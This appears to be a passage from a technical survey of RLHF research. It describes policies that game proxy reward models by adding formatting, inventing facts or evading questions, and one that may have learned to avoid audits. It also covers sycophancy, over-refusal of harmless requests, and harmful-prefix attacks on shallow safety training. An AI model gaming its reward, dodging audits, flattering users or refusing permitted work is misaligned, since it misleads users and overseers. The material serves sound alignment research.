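| Separate heads | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2 | 72.8 | 82.9 | 89.7 |

Separate heads removed nearly all of the bias and kept the accuracy. But if longer answers really are better for some prompts, forcing the quality score to ignore length discards a true signal, and this test could not detect that loss. The method also works only for features that someone has thought of and a program can count.

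### What deleting one feature shows

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured how much of a policy's reward comes from each feature. They trained two small policies, Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, against reward models built on the same two networks. Each of the four combinations had three runs of 600 steps. Two Skywork reward models with 8 billion parameters each labelled the training pairs, and the average of their scores served as the gold reward. The researchers put all scores on one scale and calculated how much of the proxy gain the gold reward failed to match:

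unsupported share = 1 − gold gain / proxy gain

The unsupported share is the fraction of the rise in proxy reward that the gold reward does not match. If the proxy reward rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold reward by 1.2, the unsupported share is 40%. By the end of training, it was 41% and 43% for the Qwen policies and 61% and 66% for the Llama policies. In one Qwen run, it grew from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. The gold reward mostly levelled off and never fell by more than 0.10 standard deviations, so the later steps wasted computation more than they harmed the answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the gold reward's stability to the KL penalty.

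To find where the unsupported gain came from, they deleted one feature from an answer, left the rest unchanged, and scored it again. Suppose an answer with headers gets 1.5 from the proxy and 0.9 from the gold reward, and the same answer without headers gets 1.1 and 0.8. The headers add 0.4 to the proxy score but only 0.1 to the gold score, so the unsupported gain from headers is 0.3.

Formatting accounted for 35% of the unsupported gain when the Qwen policy trained on the Qwen reward model, but for at most 4% with the Llama reward model. Lists of external resources accounted for about 5% with the Llama reward model. When the researchers deleted all eight features they had rules for, those features together accounted for 6% to 30% of the gain. Length differences were associated with 14% to 30%, which partly overlaps with the share from formatting. At least half of the unsupported gain therefore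 came from something else.

The policies' answers grew longer even though the gold reward's labels favored the shorter answer in 55.6% of the training pairs. With the Llama reward model, the Qwen policy's answers went from 218 to 847 tokens. Checking the labels for a length bias is therefore not enough.

Adding up the effects of removing features one at a time can also misstate their combined effect. In a follow-up, *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) edited 18,537 answers. Removing headers and bold text lowered the proxy reward by 0.17 standard deviations, and removing list markers lowered it by 0.03. Removing all three lowered it by 0.49, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. The joint edit also merged the list items into one paragraph, which may account for part of the difference.

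### Inventing facts or avoiding questions

Some of the remaining unsupported reward came from what the answers claimed. Wang, Du and colleagues asked the policies about 300 studies, laws, novels, prizes, towns and companies that do not exist, such as the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". They also asked 300 factual questions that do have answers:

| Policy | Reward model | Invented details | Left real questions unanswered | Answered correctly |
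|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None (before training) | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | None (before training) | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% | 2% |

Policies trained on the Qwen reward model answered nearly everything and made up what they did not know, while those trained on the Llama reward model typically explained how to look the answer up. Both reward models were 79.8% accurate on held-out pairs, so a developer could not have predicted either behaviour from an ordinary benchmark score.

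The policies already invented details 83% to 95% of the time before this training, so the larger change is the drop in invented details under the Llama reward model. The same policies also stopped answering questions they had previously got right, so the drop is not a gain in honesty.

The reward models' scores explain most of this pattern. On answers from the untrained policies, the Qwen reward model scored invented details 0.46 and 0.73 standard deviations above an admission of uncertainty. The Llama reward model scored the two about equally on the Qwen policy's answers. It scored inventions 0.56 standard deviations higher on the Llama policy's answers, yet that policy still learned to avoid questions, so scores on the starting answers only partly predict what a policy learns. Both reward models scored answers that repeated a user's wrong suggestion about the same as other answers, and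 such answers did not become more common.

The experiment cannot show that Qwen reward models cause invention and Llama ones cause evasion, because the two reward models differed in training data as well as base model. To match their accuracy, the researchers trained the Qwen reward model on 3,000 pairs and the Llama one on 20,000. The amount of data mattered more than the relationship between policy and reward model. In best-of-64 sampling, the unsupported share fell from 42% with 5,000 training pairs to 17% with 80,000. A reward model built on the same network as the policy scored that policy's answers about 0.1 standard deviations too high, but optimisation did not widen this gap.

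Policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters store few facts, which probably makes both bluffing and evasion more common than in a larger model. Only the finding about formatting extends to larger models. In three public series with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the share of answers with heavy formatting rose by 15 to 24 percentage points during preference training, then stayed level during training on verifiable rewards. Nobody has yet repeated the tests for invented facts or the deletion measurements on policies as large as the ones companies deploy.

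### Auditing a share of the answers

If a more trusted score is too expensive to use on every answer, a developer can apply it to a random few. Wang and colleagues tested this with the Qwen policy and the Qwen reward model. An answer that escapes the audit earns its proxy reward. An audited answer earns

gold reward − F × (unsupported reward above a tolerance)

where F sets the size of the fine, and the tolerance is a level that 90% of the starting policy's answers stay below. The researchers changed the audit rate and F together, so that their product was always 1. For an answer 0.2 above the tolerance, a 2% audit rate comes with a fine of 10, a 5% rate with a fine of 4, and a 20% rate with a fine of 1. The expected fine is 0.2 in each case.

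Because audits put the gold reward into training, it can no longer serve as an independent measure. Two Gemma 4 models judged the final answers instead, comparing them with the starting policy's on 300 prompts:

| Treatment | Answers audited | F | Judged win rate | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 0% | | 66.6% | 1.67 |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 1.72 |
| Intermediate audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 1.71 |
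| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 1.90 |
| Audits of suspicious answers | 8% | 20 | 73.1% | 1.67 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | 2.24 |
| Length penalty | 0% | | 60.4% | 1.27 |
| Lower of two reward models' scores | 0% | | 61.4% | 1.78 |

The win rate rose by about 4 points for each tenfold increase in the audit rate. Rare, severe audits cut the unsupported share from 41% to 20% but hardly improved the answers. A large penalty on a few answers dominates the update that includes them. The most negative advantage was −28.7 at a 2% audit rate and −7.5 at 20%.

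Frequent audits also add more of the gold reward to training, which could help even without fines. At a 5% audit rate, audits without fines reached 68.0%, so fines accounted for most of the improvement at that rate. The researchers did not make this comparison at 20%, where the gold reward is used four times as often. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% added only half a point, so the lower rate improves results more per audit.

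Auditing suspicious answers means checking those that the Qwen reward model scored much higher than the Llama one did. This gave the best result of any partial audit, but its lead over randomly auditing 5% of answers was within the margin of error, and the improvement per audit was about the same for both methods. The rule was meant to select 5% of answers but selected 8%, because the two reward models disagreed more as the policy changed. Slightly more answers than expected had disagreement scores just below the threshold, which may mean the policy was learning to avoid audits, though the excess could be chance.

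The last two rows are weaker evidence because they have only two runs each. The researchers chose the length penalty in a 150-step pilot, where it kept answers close to their original length of about 240 tokens. Over 600 steps, the same penalty cut them to 152 tokens. The result is evidence against a fixed penalty, but it does not show that correcting for length is harmful. The researchers did not try separate heads.

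When training used a small ensemble, taking the lower of two reward models' scores, answers grew to 728 tokens, probably because both models had learned to favour length. These answers scored higher on the gold reward than those from the run with no audit, but the judges rated them much lower. Whether the ensemble lowered quality therefore depends on which measure is right.

### Predicting the effect of a new reward model

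A team that corrects its reward model usually has to run reinforcement learning to find out what the correction does. The follow-up study proposes a way to forecast the effect using only answers from the current policy, scored by the old and new reward models.

Take four answers to one prompt, with these header counts and changes in reward:

| Headers | Difference from the average of 3 | Change in reward | Product |
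|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 4 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 6 | 3 | −0.3 | −0.9 |

The average change in reward is 0, so the covariance is the average of the products, −2.0 / 4 = −0.5. It is negative, so the policy should use fewer headers than it would have under the old reward model. The rule follows from the way training reweights answers. If the four answers start out equally likely and training multiplies each probability by exp(change in reward), the average number of headers falls from 3 to 2.51, almost exactly the predicted 0.5. Real training may move the policy more or less than this, so the forecast includes a coefficient κ:

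change in a feature ≈ κ × covariance of the feature with the change in reward

The covariance is calculated separately for each prompt and then averaged. The direction of the change does not depend on κ, which a team can estimate from an earlier run.

To test the rule, Wang and colleagues retrained the proxy to raise or lower the value of one of four features: headers and bold text, list markers, closing summaries, or resource lists. This gave eight altered reward models and one unaltered control. They trained six Qwen policies separately against each of the nine, for 54 runs of 200 steps each, and fixed every forecast in advance. With two of the altered models, one that raised the value of summaries and one that lowered the value of headers, answers grew until 30% to 48% of them hit the length limit. The researchers excluded both models from the main analysis under a criterion they had set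 beforehand.

Six altered models and four features gave 24 changes to predict. For 20 of them, the covariance rule predicted the same direction at every starting policy, and all 20 predictions were correct. With one κ per feature fitted to the results, the rule also explained 82% of the change in headers, list markers and length. A rival forecast, based on how much deleting each feature changes the reward, got the same 20 directions right but explained only 50%. Nearly all of that gap comes from length, where the covariance rule explained 84% and the rival 7%. The rival was better for headers. Deleting a header does not show that a retrained reward model has also begun to favour the long answers that contain headers.

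The researchers then replaced the proxy with reward models trained on more data, which is a more ordinary change, and kept κ from the earlier runs. The rule explained 66% of the change at three starting policies. That figure is a fairer guide than 82% to what another team might expect, because the researchers fitted nothing to the new results.

Teams care more about quality than about headers, and the same calculation can forecast unsupported reward if a gold score is available. The forecast ranking of the six altered reward models had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the actual ranking between steps 20 and 30. By step 200, the correlation was −0.77, so the models forecast to be best were mostly among the worst. The actual ranking at step 25 had also reversed by step 200, so a short pilot run would have been just as misleading.

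The reversal seems to depend on how far the policy moves. The policy moved furthest when headers lost value, and it cut headers two to three times as much as predicted. In a separate test, the researchers recalculated the covariance after 400 steps of such training. The incentive to remove formatting had doubled at a high KL coefficient and changed direction at a low one. The reward models trained on more data kept their ranking to step 200, but none of these models lowered the value of headers. A team can therefore use the forecast to reject a poor candidate with only about 16 answers to each of a few hundred prompts, but should repeat the calculation at later checkpoints.

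This test extends the audit study rather than independently checking it, because it used the same small Qwen policy, prompts and gold models, and the two papers share most of their authors. The rule rests on general mathematics and also held with GRPO, so it is more likely to carry over to larger models than the specific list of features these reward models overvalued.

### Retraining the reward model in rounds

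Unlike the corrections above, collecting new comparisons on the trained policy's answers doesn't require anyone to identify the fault beforehand or to have a better score available. If the policy has learned to add pointless resource lists, annotators see those lists and can reject them, and the next reward model learns from their labels.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated this process on the AlpacaFarm benchmark, with a gold reward model in place of annotators. Over-optimisation shrank each round as the reward models came closer to the gold reward, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. These results are less encouraging than Gao and colleagues' untested formula, which sets no limit on the gain from adding stages.

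Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of starting each round and found that restarting from the original policy was the most robust, though it left less room for optimisation. Continuing from the latest policy keeps its real improvements along with any ways it has learned to exploit the reward model, and a restart discards both.

In this simulation, the gold model that labels the data in every round is also used to measure success later. But human annotators can repeat the same bias in every round, such as a preference for longer answers.

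## Training for helpfulness and harmlessness together

Fresh labels in every round are of limited use if the annotators' question is unclear. "Which answer is better?" combines two questions: whether an answer helps the user, and whether it could contribute to harm. Suppose a user asks how much paracetamol is too much for an adult, and a model writes three answers:

- A bare refusal, with no further information.
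- A careful answer, which gives the daily maximum on the packet, warns that liver damage can begin before any symptoms, and tells anyone who has taken more to call a doctor or poison centre at once.
- A detailed answer, which also works out a fatal dose.

When a question mentions overdoses, an annotator who imagines a nurse asking may prefer a detailed answer to a refusal, while one who imagines a person in crisis will choose the refusal. The label records the choice but not who the annotator imagined. A reward model trained on such labels can learn to favour refusals whenever a question mentions overdoses, or to favour detail even when it is dangerous.

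*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy at OpenAI that refused every harmless request in the test set after training on human safety comparisons. Annotators had included a bad refusal for only a third of the harmless prompts, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The safety comparisons made up just 1% of the reward model's training data, but the reward model still scored needless refusals almost as high as helpful answers. The researchers fixed this by replacing one of the weaker answers to each harmless prompt with a refusal.

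Training on a single label can also improve safety too little. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) collected overall preferences and separate judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness on the same set of answers. PPO with the overall preferences made the policy notably more helpful, but reduced harm much less than their method, which used the separate judgments.

Annotators also agreed more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. They agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness comparisons and 66.5% of safety comparisons, compared with 61.7% of overall preferences. The distinction was not intuitive, though, and the researchers had to write two guides to explain it. *BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the labelling scheme, found no significant correlation between the helpfulness reward and whether an answer was safe, so one score cannot replace the other.

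### A reward model and a cost model

In Safe RLHF, annotators first check each answer against 14 categories of harm and mark it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then compare pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness comparisons and safety marks train a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers:

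loss = −log σ(C(more harmful) − C(less harmful)) − log σ(s₁ · C(more harmful)) − log σ(s₂ · C(less harmful))

C is the cost, and s₁ and s₂ are +1 for an answer marked harmful and −1 for one marked safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between the two costs. The other two terms set the zero point by pushing the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. If the detailed paracetamol answer has a cost of 2 and the careful one −1, the loss is 0.49. Adding 2 to both costs leaves the first term unchanged but makes the careful answer's cost positive, and the loss rises to 1.38.

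Ideally, the policy would earn as much reward as possible without ever writing an answer with a positive cost. Dai and colleagues found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

maximise J_R = E[R], subject to J_C = E[C] + d ≤ 0

The average cost must therefore be no higher than −d. The Lagrangian turns the limit into a penalty with an adjustable weight, λ:

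min over policies, max over λ ≥ 0, of −J_R + λ · J_C

For a single answer, this amounts to scoring it by reward minus λ times cost. With made-up rewards and costs for the three paracetamol answers, the best one depends on λ:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.6 | Score at λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | −1 | −4 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| Careful | 2 | −1 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
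| Detailed | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.0 |

A weight that is too low favours the dangerous answer, and one that is too high favours the needless refusal. Safe RLHF adjusts the weight during training:

log λ_new = log λ_old + α · λ_old · J_C

In the third round of training, α was 0.04, λ started at 1, and the limit on the average cost was −3. If the average cost is −1, then J_C is −1 + 3 = 2, log λ rises from 0 to 0.08, and λ becomes 1.083. If the average cost later falls to −5, J_C is −2 and the next update lowers λ to 0.993. The penalty therefore grows while the policy is over the limit and shrinks once it is under. A developer still has to choose the limit, and a very strict limit will push λ into the range where refusals score highest.

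Dai and colleagues applied the method to Alpaca-7B for three rounds. They collected new labels each round and, from the second round, added prompts from adversarial testing. Annotators marked 53.1% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.5% of the final model's. Human evaluators rated the final model 364 Elo points higher than the original for helpfulness and 238 higher for harmlessness, or win rates of about 89% and 80%. Alpaca-7B was a weak starting point, and the experiment did not separately measure how often the final model refused harmless requests.

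The researchers also tried seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The extreme values improved performance on one goal but worsened it on the other, and the moderate values of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable weight. In theory, fixing the weight at the value the adjustable method eventually reaches should lead to the same best policy, so the adjustable method's main advantage may be that it finds this value without a search. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) points out that the method also needs computing power to train a reward model, a cost model and the policy, and proposes a DPO-style alternative. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same update of λ to multimodal models.

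### What an average limit allows

A policy can meet the average limit and still give some very harmful answers, such as fatal-dose calculations, if enough of its answers to other questions are very safe. For example, if 95 answers have a cost of −4 and five have a cost of 10, the average is −3.3, which satisfies a limit of −3. The cost is also a learned score, not a measure of injury. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model, trained on data from all three rounds, correctly classified 85.8% of test answers as safe or harmful, so some dangerous answers may not raise the average.

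*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two later replacements for the limit on the average. HC-RLHF (2025) requires high statistical confidence that the policy meets its safety requirement. This protects against an unrepresentative sample of answers, but rare severe harm remains possible if the requirement still concerns an average. RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. Under the simplest such constraint, the share of answers above any given cost may not exceed the share in a reference distribution. If 1% of the reference answers have a cost above 5, the policy in the example would fail because 5% of its answers do.

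Even this approach depends on the cost model recognising dangerous answers. A developer who is especially worried about one kind of harm needs a test set for it, because failures in a category that makes up a thousandth of all prompts barely change the overall average.

### Adding written rules to the reward

Mu and colleagues replaced most of the human safety labels with written rules. Their policy sorts requests into three groups. The model should comply with harmless requests, briefly refuse requests for things like criminal advice, and respond with empathy to users at risk of self-harm without giving methods. The policy would probably allow an answer to a neutral question about paracetamol limits but require the empathetic response if the user said they wanted to die.

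The rules consist of propositions, simple statements that are either true or false of an answer, such as "contains judgmental language" or "expresses an inability to comply". A language model estimates the probability that each one is true. Each group of requests has its own set of about 20 such features, and the reward is

total reward = reward model's score + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where φ is a feature, usually one of these probabilities, and w is its weight. Rubric rewards also add up judgments on written criteria, but here the rules correct an existing reward model.

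Take the neutral paracetamol question, with illustrative weights of +1 for complying, −2 for refusing and −1 for judgmental language:

| Answer | Reward model | Complies | Refuses | Judgmental | Rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1.2 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 2.06 |
| Bare refusal | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.10 | −2.04 | −0.54 |

The reward model wrongly prefers the refusal, and the rules reverse the order. To fit the weights, the researchers had a model write good and bad answers to each prompt, then penalised every pair in which the better answer's total did not exceed the worse one's by at least 1. Fitting them takes a few minutes on a laptop. People labelled only 518 answers, which the researchers used to refine the prompts for the grading model.

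They trained three versions of a large model with PPO. In the main human evaluation, members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model had written them:

| Training | Answers without disallowed content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

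The model trained with rules had a lower rate of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, than the model trained on human labels (3.0% against 15.3%), but it produced some disallowed content that the human-label model avoided. On unsafe prompts from public chat logs, an automated moderation tool passed 95.9% of the rule-trained model's answers and 99.0% of the human-label model's. Mu and colleagues combine the two kinds of error in an F1 score, which was 97.1 for the rule-trained model and 91.7 for the human-label model. The score weights both kinds equally, which may not suit a developer who worries more about answers that give fatal doses than about over-refusal.

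Accuracy on the propositions rose from 44% with the smallest grading model to 94% with the largest, and policies trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests. Adding the rules to the overcautious reward model trained on human safety labels also cut over-refusal by 16 percentage points in a medium-sized policy. Changing a rule is much quicker than collecting new labels, but the approach suits behaviour that people can describe precisely.

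### Rewarding help within safety limits

Mu and colleagues' rules still depend on first classifying a request as one to answer or one to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) shows that a small change in wording can change that decision. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical instructions for igniting pyrotechnics when the request was worded neutrally, but refused when a slightly more suspicious wording asked for the same information. The paper proposes judging the answer instead of guessing the user's intent, an approach OpenAI used for GPT-5.

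Training starts with examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. To produce these examples, a reasoning model reads the written safety policy before it answers. The policy text is then removed from the prompt, so the trained model has to learn to apply it without seeing it. In the reinforcement learning stage, one model scores helpfulness, h, from 0 to 1, another scores compliance with the safety policy, s, from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

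reward = h × s

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as pointing the user to a safe alternative. Some plausible scores for the paracetamol question show the effect of multiplying:

| Answer | h | s | h + s | h × s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.10 |
| Careful | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| Careful, with a rough danger threshold | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| Detailed | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

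When the scores are multiplied, no amount of helpfulness can make up for a severe violation, and a bare refusal gets little reward. Helpfulness can still outweigh a milder violation. If the careful answer scored only 0.6 for helpfulness, the borderline answer would get a higher reward.

Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one with refusals and one with safe-completions, and compared them on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. According to automated graders, safe-completion training made answers safer when the user's intent was unclear, and kept safety similar on clearly benign or malicious prompts. There was a small decline on malicious prompts about illicit activity. For 2,000 prompts about illicit activity, human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy also compared the answers:

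| Comparison | Rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models: refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched models: safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusal training) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe-completions) | 90% | 56% |

The matched pair is better evidence than the comparison between GPT-5 and o3, because those two models differ in much more than their safety training. Some of the gain in helpfulness follows from the goal itself, since a refusal that offers useful alternatives will usually seem more helpful than one that doesn't.

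GPT-5's remaining failures were also less serious than o3's. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, automated graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Reporting severity helps with the problem of average limits because it shows whether the rare failures are mild or grave. Yuan and colleagues did not compare their method with Safe RLHF or rule-based rewards, so it is unclear which works best on the same model and data.

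### Safety beyond the first few tokens

A model can pass these tests with safety training that affects little more than the opening of an answer. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with their pretrained versions. On harmful answers, the two versions' token probabilities differed far more in the first few tokens than later. Starting a pretrained Llama 2 model's answer with a suitable refusal phrase cut harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training.

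Training encourages this shortcut. People writing example answers do not begin with harmful advice and then change course, so supervised fine-tuning includes no such cases. In reinforcement learning, a policy that has learned to open with a refusal almost never writes a harmful opening, so it gets little practice at recovering from one. If the opening does go wrong, the rest of the answer may be nearly as harmful as the pretrained model's. For example, a reply about paracetamol could begin with the maximum daily dose and go on to fatal doses because the model has not learned to stop partway through an answer.

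As a remedy, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 training examples in which an answer begins with up to 100 tokens of harmful text and then turns into a refusal. To preserve the model's usefulness, they mixed in ordinary requests with its original answers. In Llama 2 7B Chat, the rate of harmful continuations after a harmful opening fell from 42–57% to 3–5%, while the win rate on general instructions fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Other attacks became less effective but still sometimes worked, and deliberate fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the safety training.

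Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model less harmless. Training the same Llama model to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 23.4%. Limiting how much training could change the first five tokens of its answers kept the rate at 3.2%, with almost no loss in summary quality. On school mathematics, however, the limit lowered accuracy from 41.7% to 37.4%.

Later work looks for changes beyond an answer's opening words. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trained models on preference pairs in stages. Averaged over three models, this suppressed tokens 20 to 100 of unsafe answers 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that signals of harmfulness inside the network become clearer as a harmful answer goes on, but are easiest to read at the markers that open the assistant's turn. A developer can insert such a marker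 partway through an answer to check for harm, without relying on the model's opening words.

### The cost in refusals and ability

Stronger safety training often makes a model refuse more harmless requests. A common test question is how to kill a Python process, that is, stop a program. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces the problem to harmless wording that appears alongside refusals in the training data. If most training questions about overdoses end in a refusal, the model may learn to refuse a nurse's question about them too. Including such wording in harmless examples gave a better balance between resisting attacks and answering ordinary questions.

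Other methods, such as the one in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), train the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that look similar. Some instead adjust the network's internal signals while it writes. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) notes that existing remedies do little to explain why models refuse harmless requests after training on correct safety labels.

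Safety training doesn't always make a model much less helpful. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) spread safety training more widely through several models. Over-refusal rose slightly in Gemma 2 2B and stayed the same or fell slightly in the others. Mu and colleagues found no clear loss of general ability. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their model scored 75.9% with helpfulness data alone, 75.6% with human safety labels and 74.4% with rule-based rewards, with standard errors of almost a point. Yet the same human labels increased over-refusal by 13 percentage points. A knowledge test can therefore miss the main loss of helpfulness from safety training, because it doesn't include the sensitive questions that a model might needlessly refuse.

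Tests of safety alone miss the opposite failure, since a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) therefore measures needless refusals and harmful compliance together, across several benchmarks and model families. A team could write harmless and harmful versions of the paracetamol question with similar wording and report both error rates for every checkpoint.

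## Flattery, deception and corrupted labels

Annotators can usually recognise a needless refusal or a harmful answer as a mistake. But they may prefer an answer that agrees with the user's error, or argues well for a wrong result, to a better one. A reward model that accurately predicts their choices will then score the worse answer higher. A KL penalty can limit how much such labels change the policy, but it doesn't correct them.

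### What the labels reward

The best-known of these faults is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear instead of what is accurate or warranted. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in the helpfulness comparisons of HH-RLHF. They used logistic regression to predict which answer in each pair people preferred, based on 23 features. Other features being equal, people somewhat preferred answers that matched the user's beliefs. They also preferred truthful answers, so the two preferences conflict whenever the user is wrong.

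Agreement is often the right response, though. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore recorded whether each user's claim was valid. A language model rated answers from 0, a strong challenge to the claim, to 6, an explicit endorsement. In a validation test, its judgments of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the human majority in 92% of cases. The last three rows of the table give the share of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less agreeable:

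| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer more agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Difference, all claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Difference, valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Difference, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

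The average preference for agreement is small, and much of it comes from cases where the user was right. But voters on Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement with bad moral or interpersonal claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues take the overall pattern as evidence against the simple view that annotators like flattery. However, they did not train any models on these labels, and training can greatly amplify a weak preference, as it did with answer length on WebGPT. A reward model trained on many examples of agreement with valid claims may also learn to favour agreement in general.

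### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes sycophancy worse. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies something false, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the user and those that correct the user. The optimal policy weights answers by exp(reward/β), so agreement becomes more common exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average weight than the correcting ones.

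Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1 higher than every correcting one, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e² ≈ 7.4. A policy that agreed 20% of the time before training will agree 65% of the time afterwards, while one that agreed 1% of the time will reach only 7%. A model that rarely makes the mistake before training is therefore partly protected.

When optimisation is strong, comparing the average rewards of agreeing and correcting answers can give the wrong prediction of whether agreement will rise or fall. Suppose all correcting answers score 0, while 95% of agreeing answers score −0.5 and the other 5% are charming and score 3. Agreeing answers then average −0.33. Under weak optimisation (β = 10), agreement falls slightly, from 20% to 19.5%. Under stronger optimisation (β = 1), the charming answers gain enough weight to raise agreement from 20% to 28%, the opposite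 of the change seen under weak optimisation.

The reward gap comes from pairs in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the average gap equals the average log-odds that people prefer the agreeing answer, so large majorities affect it more than small ones. If 60% of people prefer the agreeing answer in nine such pairs but only 1% do in a tenth, the average log-odds are (9 × 0.41 − 4.60) / 10 = −0.09. Correcting answers then get a higher reward on average, even though most people prefer the agreeing answer in nine of the ten pairs.

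Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user above correction. They took factual questions and added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection to the model's first answer. For each prompt, they instructed a model to write 64 agreeing answers and 64 correcting ones. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As n grew, best-of-n sampling made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. A PPO-trained model was also more sycophantic overall than the supervised model it started from. The 30–40% figure may not hold for answers that a policy writes without being instructed to agree or correct.

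They also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. It subtracts a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer to a false claim:

penalty = β · log(average of exp(r/β) for agreeing answers / average for correcting answers)

If this is negative, the penalty is 0. In the first example the penalty is 1, which cancels the agreeing answers' advantage, so the policy still agrees 20% of the time. Shapira and colleagues did not train a policy with this correction, but they cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy in best-of-n sampling. The correction is hard to apply in practice because the program has to detect both that the user is wrong and that the answer agrees, and a policy can learn to exploit the detector's errors.

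Shapira and colleagues conjecture that labels are more biased when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because people who hold a misconception expressed in the prompt will prefer answers that confirm it. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own prompts, and their strong preference for agreement with invalid moral claims fits this conjecture, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test it.

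### Sycophancy that starts earlier

Sycophancy also has sources other than preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 checkpoints, ranging from pretrained networks to released models, from five model families with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model answered multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B".

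How often a model changes its answer is a misleading measure of a suggestion's influence, because it also depends on how strongly the model favoured its original answer. Suppose a pretrained model favours the right answer over B by 1 in log-odds. A suggestion that moves it 1.5 towards B changes its answer. If the released version starts with a lead of 3 and the suggestion moves it by 2.5, its answer stays the same, although the suggestion had more influence.

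Yao and colleagues measured two behaviours and found that they have different origins. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. Pretrained models mostly did not give up a stated answer when the user objected, but every later checkpoint showed this behaviour. Some of those checkpoints had been through only supervised fine-tuning, so preference labels cannot be the whole cause. When the user's objection named another answer, most of the later models dropped firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones, which looks more like compliance than a response to evidence. A penalty that only stops preference training from adding sycophancy would not remove the sycophancy learned in earlier stages.

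### Rubrics that reward agreement

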